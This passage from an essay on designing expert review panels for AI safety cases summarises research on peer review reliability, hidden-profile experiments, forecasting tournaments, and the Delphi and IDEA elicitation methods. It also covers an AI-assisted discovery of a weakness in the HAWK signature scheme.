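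*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) takes another approach, estimating how often people will run into undiscovered software faults without counting those faults. If testers run 500 trials and encounter five faults exactly once each, the chance that the next trial will reveal a new fault is, on average, at most 5 in 500, or 1%. In simulations with known faults, the average estimate always slightly overestimated the risk.

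This works only if the trials resemble real use. Ordinary customers may behave much like testers, but criminals will look for whatever the testers missed, and once they find a way past the filter, they will keep using it.

### A weakness that two years of review missed

A serious fault in HAWK recently went unnoticed through two rounds of expert review over two years. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for verifying who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US government standard. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), wanted it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

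Then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

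HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a grid could exploit it. They didn't know whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that an attacker could find, and the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

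The finding was easy to check because the attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026). In contrast, another of the model's results, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, can't be run in practice, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in it.

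The key idea for the HAWK attack was nearly lost. Two copies of the model began to investigate it, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to make it work. A human inspection team could easily miss a fault in the same way if the only reviewer looking at it dismisses it.

The HAWK case shows that two years without a serious finding doesn't mean a design is sound. But one case can't show how often expert review fails, especially a case that became known because the search for attacks succeeded. Anthropic describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found, and its work on some other ciphers produced only small improvements. To estimate a failure rate, one would need to know how many designs the model examined and how many of them had serious weaknesses that nobody found.

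The HAWK case is better evidence for adding a reviewer who searches in a new way than for replacing a panel with its best member. It does not show that one person is better than a panel, because nobody recorded how many hours the earlier experts spent on HAWK, and they did not have the AI model the researcher used. The researcher also directed several copies of the model, which worked separately and exchanged messages, much like a panel.

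### Two committees, the same papers

A verdict is harder to study than a list of faults because there is often no known right answer, so researchers have asked whether a second panel would reach the same verdict. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees agreed to accept 22 papers and reject 101, but disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

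Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39% of them. The reviewers' judgments therefore had something in common, but acceptance also took a fair amount of luck. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half the accepted papers would again have changed with the other committee.

If a question has a right answer and two panels give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Panels that disagree 26% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 13% of the time on average. Their error rate could be much higher, because both panels can be wrong even when they agree.

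Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report no correlation among the accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since they also reflect fashion and an author's fame.

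They also estimated that about half the variation in individual scores came from reviewers' own tastes. If so, two reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.5, and the average scores of two panels of three would correlate at 0.75. With ten reviewers on each panel, the correlation would rise to 0.91. But averaging reduces only the effect of individual tastes, not that of shared prejudices. If everyone in a field underrates a new method, two large panels will reliably reject the papers that use it.

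### Grant panels

Panels that award research grants have similar problems. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers evaluate 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of which had received funding. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas random decisions would have reversed half.

Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. For *"Your comments are meaner than your score"* (2017), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and gave them the same applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other, but the different panels agreed less. Each panel had apparently settled on its own standard. Someone who watched only one of these meetings might have taken the growing agreement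 as a sign that the panel was getting closer to the truth.

Two studies also tested whether grant panels' scores predict research output. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health and found that those with better review scores led to more publications and citations. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed only the grants in this data that scored in the top fifth, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these would be more productive.

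The two findings are compatible with each other and with the results from NeurIPS. Panels seem able to tell strong work from weak, but they are much worse at ranking work that is all fairly strong. Neither study could measure what the rejected applications would have achieved. The difference in panel performance suggests that a judgment that a safety case is clearly inadequate deserves more trust than a judgment that a plausible case barely meets the standard.

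### Pooled diagnoses

In medicine, researchers can often find out who was right. The study of breast and skin cancer mentioned earlier, *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), used diagnoses that 101 radiologists and 40 dermatologists had made separately, on cases where the true diagnosis was known. Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups of these doctors and combined their diagnoses in two ways, by majority vote and by following whichever doctor was most confident about each case.

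As in the X-ray study, both methods beat the best doctor in the group only when the doctors were about equally accurate. This held for groups of different sizes, whether the best doctor was excellent or merely good. The group could beat its best member without the doctors talking to each other.

Medical panels also have to balance two kinds of error. A doctor can miss a cancer or raise the alarm about a healthy patient, and the voting rule affects which happens more often. Suppose three doctors each catch 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients, with independent errors:

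| When the panel raises the alarm | Cancers caught | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor decides alone | 80% | 90% |
| Any of the three suspects cancer | 99% | 73% |
| At least two suspect cancer | 90% | 97% |
| All three suspect cancer | 51% | 99.9% |

A majority vote misses fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms than a single doctor. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the panel may still prefer to act whenever any doctor is worried. A company that reviews a dangerous AI system could likewise let any reviewer delay the release until someone has investigated the concern.

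To choose such a rule based on evidence, the company would need to know how often its reviewers approve dangerous systems and how often they object to safe ones. Doctors can learn their error rates from biopsies and patients' later outcomes. The closest substitute for safety reviewers may be to plant known faults in a practice case and see who objects, though Briand and colleagues cite a warning that planted software faults are much easier to find than natural ones.

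## Bringing out what only one reviewer knows

Letting any reviewer delay a release works only if at least one is worried enough to object. Sometimes nobody is, because each reviewer knows only a few of the reasons for concern.

Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a company should release the AI assistant that criminals might use against hospitals, or delay it for more tests. Eleven equally important facts bear on the decision. All three reviewers know the five facts in the company's file, of which four favour release and one favours delay. Each reviewer also knows two reasons for delay, from their own field, that the others don't. For example, a network engineer may know that many hospitals run older software than the copied network in the company's tests.

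| Facts | Network engineer | AI specialist | Crime analyst | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For release, known to everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| For delay, known to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| For delay, known to one reviewer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Balance | 4 to 3 for release | 4 to 3 for release | 4 to 3 for release | 7 to 4 for delay |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which the facts everyone knows favour the worse option and people can identify the better one only by pooling what they know privately. The reviewers would vote unanimously for release. Following the best reviewer would lead to the same mistake, because that person lacks four of the six private facts.

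### The student election

The table's numbers come from an illustration in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, which also reported the first experiment of this kind. University students read about three imaginary candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining facts were neutral.

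In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. In one version, members also read all of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. The members of each group still had every fact between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with only 18% when the facts were spread out among members. Discussion strengthened the mistake. In the version that favoured B, 61% of members preferred B before discussion and 75% preferred it afterwards. Only seven groups with spread-out facts chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start, as "truth-supported wins" would predict.

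### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers have repeated this experiment in many forms. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. For facts that only one member knew, the correlation was 0.50, so differences in sharing corresponded to about a quarter of the variation in performance. The correlation was only 0.21 when researchers measured performance by objective results such as profits or simulation scores.

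Teams shared less information when they had more to gain from sharing it. They shared more when their members were similar and when more members could have found the answer alone. They also favoured facts their members already had in common more strongly when the task had no checkable answer, although only four studies covered such tasks. A safety panel of specialists from different fields has all of these disadvantages when it has to reach a verdict.

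*'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports another meta-analysis, in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of private facts that were mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion that concerned private facts. Getting each private fact mentioned therefore seems more important than spending most of the discussion on private facts.

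A smaller meta-analysis, of 45 effects from 20 publications, also found that groups spend more time on facts everyone knows, but the difference was smaller than expected. It was especially small when groups had few options and talked for less than 30 minutes. A safety panel often has few options but may talk for days. These comparisons are between different studies, so they don't show that shortening a meeting would help.

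### Why private facts get lost

Part of the problem is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If everyone who knows a fact has a 50% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one reviewer comes up half the time, while a fact known to three comes up 87.5% of the time (by the same formula as for "truth wins"). In the example above, the reviewers would then mention an average of 3.9 reasons for delay and 3.5 for release, so a lead of 7 to 4 nearly disappears. If each person's chance is below about 38%, they will on average mention more reasons for release than for delay.

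Real groups show a similar gap. In the three-person discussions recorded for *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), members brought up 79% of the facts they all knew but only 55% of the facts that just one of them knew. They also repeated the shared facts more often.

People also forget facts, and most of these experiments made members hand in their notes before the discussion. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, tested how much this mattered. They gave each good or bad point about a candidate a fixed value in money and paid members according to the candidate their group chose, so nobody had a reason to disagree about which facts were important. Groups working from memory found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts, and groups with notes did so in 12 of 12. The attempts with notes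 came last, so practice may have helped. But members working from memory had recalled only a third of their facts, too few to find the best candidate reliably even if they had shared everything they remembered.

A second experiment used fewer facts, and students correctly recalled 85% of what they had read. If they had shared all of this and made no mistakes, their groups should have found the best candidate 78% of the time, but they did so only 35% of the time. The main reason was that students misremembered about 13% of their facts. Groups corrected 88% of these mistakes when several members had read the fact, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact only one member had read. Lightle and colleagues estimate that correcting both kinds of mistake equally often would have raised the success rate to 67%.

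Safety reviewers can keep the file open, so they should forget less than these students did. But a specialist can still be wrong about something no colleague understands. Lightle and colleagues suggest that members' knowledge should overlap somewhat, which is another reason to have two experts in the most important field.

Groups may also settle on an answer before comparing what they know. In one group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded, the members found that they preferred the same candidate and chose that one without mentioning any facts.

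Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) on the effect of knowing other people's preferences. In the first, 28% of participants who received invented information about the other members' preferences found the best option, compared with 61% of those who learned nothing about those preferences. In the second, groups met face to face, and 40% of those that shared facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of those that shared preferences first.

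People may choose wrongly even after hearing every fact. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, had people form a first view of the candidates from partial information and then read the transcript of a discussion that contained all the facts. No group could rush them into agreement, but they hardly ever found the best candidate. They valued facts that supported their first view more than facts that contradicted it. This need not be deliberate, because people may examine a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe, and so find more wrong with it.

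But in the transcript, other members had confirmed the commonly known facts, which could have made those facts more convincing. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) therefore gave some readers a first view that the other members' facts did not support. In another experiment, they removed all signs of a conversation. People still tended to stick to their first view. By comparing these readers with real groups, the researchers calculated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if members mentioned every fact.

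By contrast, the groups with notes in hand succeeded 12 times out of 12, even though most of those students had also started with the wrong preference. This may be because every fact in their experiment had a price, so they only had to add up the prices. Safety reviewers have to judge for themselves how much each fact matters, and their first view can influence that judgment.

### Panels that disagree at the start

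Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wanted to know whether disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong. Their 135 groups each chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the facts that each member received made the best candidate look worst. The researchers asked for everyone's preference and then put the groups together accordingly:

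| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had every fact | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The difference between the first two rows was barely statistically significant, but it has a plausible explanation. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average instead of 15, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. It made no difference to their success whether one member dissented or all three preferred different candidates.

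The 62% is surprising because the member who was right knew only some of the facts and could not have proved the case alone. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the groups became able to check the answer during the discussion, as other members added what they knew. However, the researchers had told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best, an assurance that safety reviewers don't have.

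Earlier studies had left the value of disagreement in doubt. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members facts that favoured different candidates, but this didn't help the groups find the best one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences. By contrast, *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reported that half the groups whose three members all disagreed found the best candidate, compared with none of those that agreed. But there were only three candidates, so when all three members disagreed, one of them had to favour the best candidate, a problem that using four candidates removed.

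Disagreement helps, but announcing preferences early does harm. An organisation can get some of the benefit without the harm by asking each reviewer privately for a preliminary verdict. If the verdicts differ, the panel already has the disagreement it needs. If they all agree, that isn't a good reason to skip the discussion, because three reviewers with a hidden profile would also agree. Before accepting the verdict, the organisation could ask the reviewers to search for reasons against it, or add a reviewer who thinks it is wrong.

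### Devil's advocates and other remedies

When nobody disagrees, an organisation can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups using this technique made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism, and warn that it may work less well when the better option is more deeply hidden.

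In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tried something similar by having each member argue for a different candidate. The groups discussed more facts, including private ones, but Nicholson and colleagues report that the groups' decisions were no better. This fits the finding that people discount facts that contradict their first view. Assigned roles can bring out private facts, but members still have to take those facts seriously.

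Nicholson and colleagues tested another way to make people question a decision. After choosing a job candidate, groups had to imagine that the hire had turned out badly, list the reasons and consider changing their choice. This improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. Reviewers of a safety case could easily do the same by imagining that the assistant had shut down a hospital six months after release and explaining how it happened. Their explanations might draw on knowledge that had not seemed relevant to the company's argument.

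Telling members what each of them knows about can also help. Nicholson and colleagues list this among the few measures that have improved both information exchange and decisions. If everyone knows that one reviewer used to run hospital networks, they can ask that person directly whether the copied network was realistic. But the others still can't tell if the answer is wrong, which is the problem Lightle and colleagues identified.

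It may also matter whether the members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three try to identify the culprit in a murder case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, while groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member had clues of their own. The strangers tended to combine their opinions, while the other groups tended to pool their information. A panel of outside experts who have just met may therefore need more help exchanging facts than a team that works together every day, though the team's members may also share more mistakes.

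Another option is to change what people believe about the task. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) told some groups that they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery, and others that they did not. Across five studies that compared tasks with and without a checkable answer, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more information when the task had one, and they suggest presenting tasks as if they do. Presenting a safety verdict this way could be dishonest, since the file may not contain the answer. But an organisation can truthfully present parts of the review this way, such as whether the tests gave the assistant as much time as a customer would.

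According to Nicholson and colleagues, neither changing the size of the group nor making it answer to an outside audience improved the exchange of information or the decisions. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect reviewers to share what only they know just because it has appointed more of them or plans to publish their conclusions.

### How specialists differ from the students

Most of these results come from students who had just received a few planted facts. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, were the first to give a hidden-profile task to real board members. The board members appeared unaware of their own biased decision-making, so experience of important meetings doesn't seem to be enough to make people notice this bias.

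Safety reviewers have advantages over both groups. They can take weeks, keep their notes, look things up and ask the company for more evidence. This should prevent much of the forgetting that caused many of the failures in the laboratory.

In other ways, their task is harder. A planted fact is a short sentence that is plainly good or bad for one candidate, and the person who receives it can read it out. A specialist's private knowledge usually consists of years of training. All the reviewers may read the same sentence about the copied hospital network, but only the network engineer realises that something is missing. The engineer may not mention it, thinking it is obvious or someone else has already checked it. Asking reviewers to share what they know won't help if they don't realise the others don't know it.

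The experimenters also chose facts that would mislead the group. Nobody knows how often real decisions have this structure. When the facts everyone in the group knows point to the right option, concentrating on them does little harm. Low success rates in these experiments therefore don't mean that most panels make the wrong decision.

But a safety case may come closer to a hidden profile than most decisions do. The developer writes it to argue that the system is safe, so the facts that all the reviewers share will tend to favour release, even if the developer honestly lists the weaknesses it knows about. Reasons for delay that the developer hasn't thought of will have to come from what individual reviewers know.

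Reviewers may also have reasons to keep quiet. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, note that group members often have competitive incentives, whereas most hidden-profile experiments give everyone the same goal. A reviewer who hopes to work for the developer may not want to raise a new problem, and a reviewer from a rival company may not want to reveal that company's test results.

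A panel also has a good reason to be careful with private knowledge, since that knowledge may be wrong. In the experiments, every planted fact was true, so groups that ignored one made a mistake. When only one reviewer can judge whether the assistant recognised the copied network, the others are partly justified in giving that opinion less weight than a result they can all check, but not in ignoring it.

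## What discussion adds to separate judgments

An organisation can average its reviewers' separate estimates without holding a meeting. Discussion improves on this only if it brings the average closer to the truth. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts and questions with known answers, so it applies more to verdicts than to finding faults.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project had the best forecasts in each of the first two years. Its volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed, which took 102 days on average.

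Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the experiments inside the project. In the first year, it randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working:

- Some worked alone.
- Some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts.
- Some joined online teams of up to 25 people, where they could share news, explain their reasoning and criticise each other's. They didn't have to agree, and each member submitted a separate forecast.

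Another group traded in a prediction market. The project also randomly assigned some of the volunteers who gave probabilities to receive about 45 minutes of training. One version taught people to imagine different futures. The other, which worked better, taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

In the second year, the project took the 60 best performers from the first, about the top 2%, and put them in five elite teams of 12. It called them superforecasters. The table shows the average scores of individual forecasters that year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

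| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These Brier scores use the doubled scale common in tournaments, where lower is better and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

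Team members clearly did better than people who worked alone. In the first year, people who only saw the spread of others' forecasts did better than those who worked alone but worse than teams, so some of the benefit may not require discussion. Teams also received extra training in explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism, which may account for part of their lead.

Working in teams didn't help on every question. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31 (lower is better), roughly equivalent to giving the event a constant 15% and 19%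 chance, respectively. One question isn't enough to conclude that teams are worse at rare events, but a safety panel could make the same mistake if its members reassure each other because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Teamwork, selection and averaging

The table shows scores for individual forecasters, but an organisation with a panel would normally use the panel's combined forecast. The table may therefore overstate how much teamwork helps the organisation. Suppose two people give an event a 50% and a 90% chance, and it happens. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, they score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. If they talk and both settle on 70%, each scores 0.09. Their average score has improved, but their average forecast is still 70%.

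A later analysis by Satopää and colleagues, as summarized by the blog Entropic Thoughts, suggests that teamwork helped mainly by reducing noise, meaning variation in people's forecasts that has nothing to do with what will happen. Teamwork also reduced bias and improved the use of information, but by less. Averaging separate forecasts also reduces noise, so a panel could get some of the same benefit without talking.

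The elite teams' lead combines two other effects, because the project selected good forecasters and then had them work together. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these effects in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, using data from the tournament's second and third years. They standardised each person's Brier score against everyone else's on the same question. By this measure, ordinary teams did only slightly better than people working alone, and elite teams did much better than both.

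They then compared people who had only just qualified for an elite team with people who had only just missed out. The two groups should be about equally skilled. Being invited to an elite team improved forecasters' accuracy the next year by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), so the elite teams' success was not just the result of selection.

However, besides changing whom people talked to, the invitation gave them a flattering title, training and unusually dedicated teammates. Elite forecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. An organisation that puts six reviewers in a room for an afternoon shouldn't expect the same improvement.

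Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that the elite forecasters fell back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if luck had contributed to their first-year success. The boost from joining an elite team may have hidden such a fall. Among ordinary forecasters who kept giving probabilities in the same way, *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports a correlation of only 0.38 between ranks in one season and the next. At that correlation, a good forecaster's lead over the average would typically shrink by about 60%, even after a season of more than a hundred questions.

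*Crowd Prediction Systems* also measures how much statistical methods add. In the tournament's fourth season, its researchers combined forecasts on 136 questions in several ways. The elite crowds had 122 to 139 members and the ordinary crowds more than 400:

| Method | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of team members' latest forecasts | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Weighted and adjusted average of team members' forecasts | 0.203 | 0.156 |
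| Prediction market, with no teams | 0.215 | 0.173 |

Using elite forecasters instead of the ordinary crowd helped more than using the complicated average instead of the simple one. Even two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, beat the whole ordinary crowd. But elite forecasters in the market, who couldn't discuss the questions but could learn something from the price, did nearly as well as those in teams, and the difference was not significant. Many elite forecasters had chosen whether to join a team or the market, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

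The complicated average used only recent forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records. In ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The method then pushed the weighted average, p, away from 50% using the formula pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). For ordinary teams, a was 1.5, which turns an average of 70% into 78%.

This adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, because someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. It could be dangerous in a safety case, because the same formula turns a 1% chance of disaster into 0.1%, and a panel with no record of similar forecasts can't tell whether its average was too cautious.

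None of these studies compares a team with its best member. Mellers and colleagues compared the averages of whole conditions, Horowitz and colleagues compared people on either side of a cut-off, and *Crowd Prediction Systems* compares crowds with other crowds. The project chose its elite forecasters beforehand, from their earlier scores, but it chose dozens and pooled their forecasts. The result is evidence for using a select group rather than an ordinary one, but it doesn't show how the top-ranked forecaster would have done against the rest of the elite.

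### Crowds against the people at the top

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, small groups with good records did not have the same success. Across 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, the median forecast of the whole community was usually more accurate than the median of the 5 to 30 people with the best earlier records. The top five, as a group, also did worse than the remaining forecasters. Groups of the top 20 or more beat the remaining forecasters, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

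The members of these hypothetical small groups hadn't agreed to work together or to keep their forecasts up to date, and a few old forecasts can distort the median of five people. The community median gives more weight to recent forecasts and has many more of them. Metaculus's measure of past performance also partly rewards taking part in many questions, so it may not have identified the most accurate people. The platform's own algorithm, which gives extra weight to people with good records but still includes everyone else, did best in most cases.

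Crowds do far worse when compared with whichever member turned out to be most accurate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) examined 15,455 forecasting contests from a long-running survey of professional economists. Each contest concerned one figure, such as unemployment in a certain quarter, and had 35 participants on average. The average of their forecasts beat every participant in only 1.5% of the contests, and the median did so in 2.6%.

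This is a harder test than beating a panel's best member across all questions, because a different economist can be closest on each question. With 35 different forecasts, one is usually near the true figure by luck. A 36th economist, no better or worse than the others, would also be closest only about 3% of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether to follow one economist.

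The crowd's average error was about 20%, compared with 22% for an economist picked at random, 15% for the winners and 31% for a standard statistical forecast. The crowd's advantage over a random economist was small, probably because the economists tended to make the same mistakes. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari suspect that crowds have a reputation for uncanny accuracy because people remember the successes.

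When Mannes and colleagues picked the best economist beforehand, from earlier results, averaging everyone's forecasts beat following that person.

### When the confident person is right

Discussion changes how much each person's estimate affects the group's average. Suppose four reviewers estimate how many of 500 disguised requests will get past the hospital assistant's filter, and the true number is 30. They say 10, 25, 45 and 60, which average 35. After they talk, everyone moves halfway towards the most confident member's estimate. If that member said 25, the new average is 30, which is correct, but if that member said 60, it is 47.5, which is much further off than the original 35.

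In both cases, the reviewers have in effect given one person 62.5% of the weight, up from 25%. No one chose that weighting or checked that person's record. Discussion can therefore weight reviewers by their confidence, instead of by their performance as in the method described earlier.

Psychologists Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers described an experiment on the effect of discussion to Knowledge at Wharton. Participants answered questions such as "What is the diameter of Neptune?" and rated their confidence. They then talked in small groups for two or three minutes, without having to agree, and privately entered new estimates. The researchers compared each group's average before and after the conversation.

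Only about 55% to 60% of the groups improved. The best predictor of improvement was whether the members with better first answers were also more confident than the others. When people can't tell who knows the answer, they tend to listen to whoever sounds sure, which works only if that person knows more. Groups also did better if their members could correctly name the most knowledgeable person among them.

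Participants couldn't tell whether discussion had helped. Confidence rose in about 90% of the groups, but accuracy improved in far fewer. If safety reviewers leave a meeting more confident in their verdict, the organisation shouldn't treat that as new evidence that the verdict is right.

Silver and Mellers suggested asking everyone for a reason they might be wrong, hearing every member's estimate, and telling people to change their answer only if they trust the reasons for doing so. They were still testing these suggestions. Organisations could also use seed questions to check beforehand whether reviewers are more confident when they are right.

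### Write first, then talk

Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, compared pairs' joint estimates with the average of their separate ones. When the possible answers covered a very wide range, discussion improved accuracy by helping people avoid or correct enormous errors. When the range had natural limits, as percentages do, discussion after separate estimates did about as well as averaging.

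Pairs who had not first made separate estimates did much worse on every type of question, and they considered a narrower range of answers. The first number someone mentions may seem like a reasonable starting point, and the other person may never think of the very different number they would have written down alone.

The share of requests that get past the hospital assistant's filter must lie between 0% and 100%, so averaging the separate estimates may be enough. But the number of criminals who will try to misuse the assistant could be 50 or 5,000, and discussion might reveal that someone forgot to count automated attacks.

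Agreement can also make people less willing to listen to outsiders. Bownds (2012), in *When two heads are worse than one*, reports an experiment by Minson and Mueller in which individuals and pairs made estimates and then saw someone else's estimate. The pairs were more confident than the individuals and gave the outside estimate less weight, though they were no better at judging whose estimate was more accurate. They would have been significantly more accurate had they given it as much weight as individuals did. A safety panel that has already agreed on a verdict may be reluctant to change it when a new reviewer disagrees.

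The way people discuss their estimates also affects accuracy. In an experiment in *Two to tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011), some participants asked their partner about the reasons for the partner's estimate, while others explained their own. Asking led people to move further toward their partner's estimate and improved accuracy more. In a review meeting, the network engineer could ask the crime analyst for the reasons behind a figure before defending a different one.

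A short discussion can make a group's estimates more accurate. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which members of a live audience formed groups of five and agreed on answers after about a minute of discussion. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individuals' answers. This may be because even a brief conversation corrects some of the shared errors that averaging leaves in place. The analysis covered only the groups with complete data, and the audience answered ordinary estimation questions rather than judging a new technology.

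### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without a meeting that one person could dominate. The details vary, but it usually works like this:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions. Each expert answers privately, often with reasons.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
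3. The experts privately revise their answers if they wish.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers agree or stop changing, then reports their average or median.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to ignore rank and to abandon a bad estimate without embarrassment. But they may still move their estimates towards the middle just because others are there, so the summary they see needs to include reasons as well as numbers. Suppose four reviewers put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth, who has noticed a serious flaw in the tests, puts it at 1 in 100. If the summary shows only the numbers, the fifth reviewer may give way and the panel will lose the most useful thing any member knew.

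### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It keeps Delphi's private estimates but adds a proper discussion, and it doesn't ask the experts to agree. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used it to forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant researched the questions and privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. The researchers converted every range to 80% confidence. A best guess of 10, with a range of 6 to 20 and 60% confidence, becomes a range of about 5 to 23, because each side stretches by a factor of 80/60.
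2. **Discuss.** The participants saw their group's estimates under code names and spent ten days exchanging comments by email through a facilitator. The facilitator asked people with unusually high or low estimates to explain them and cleared up questions that people had read differently.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone could privately revise their answers.
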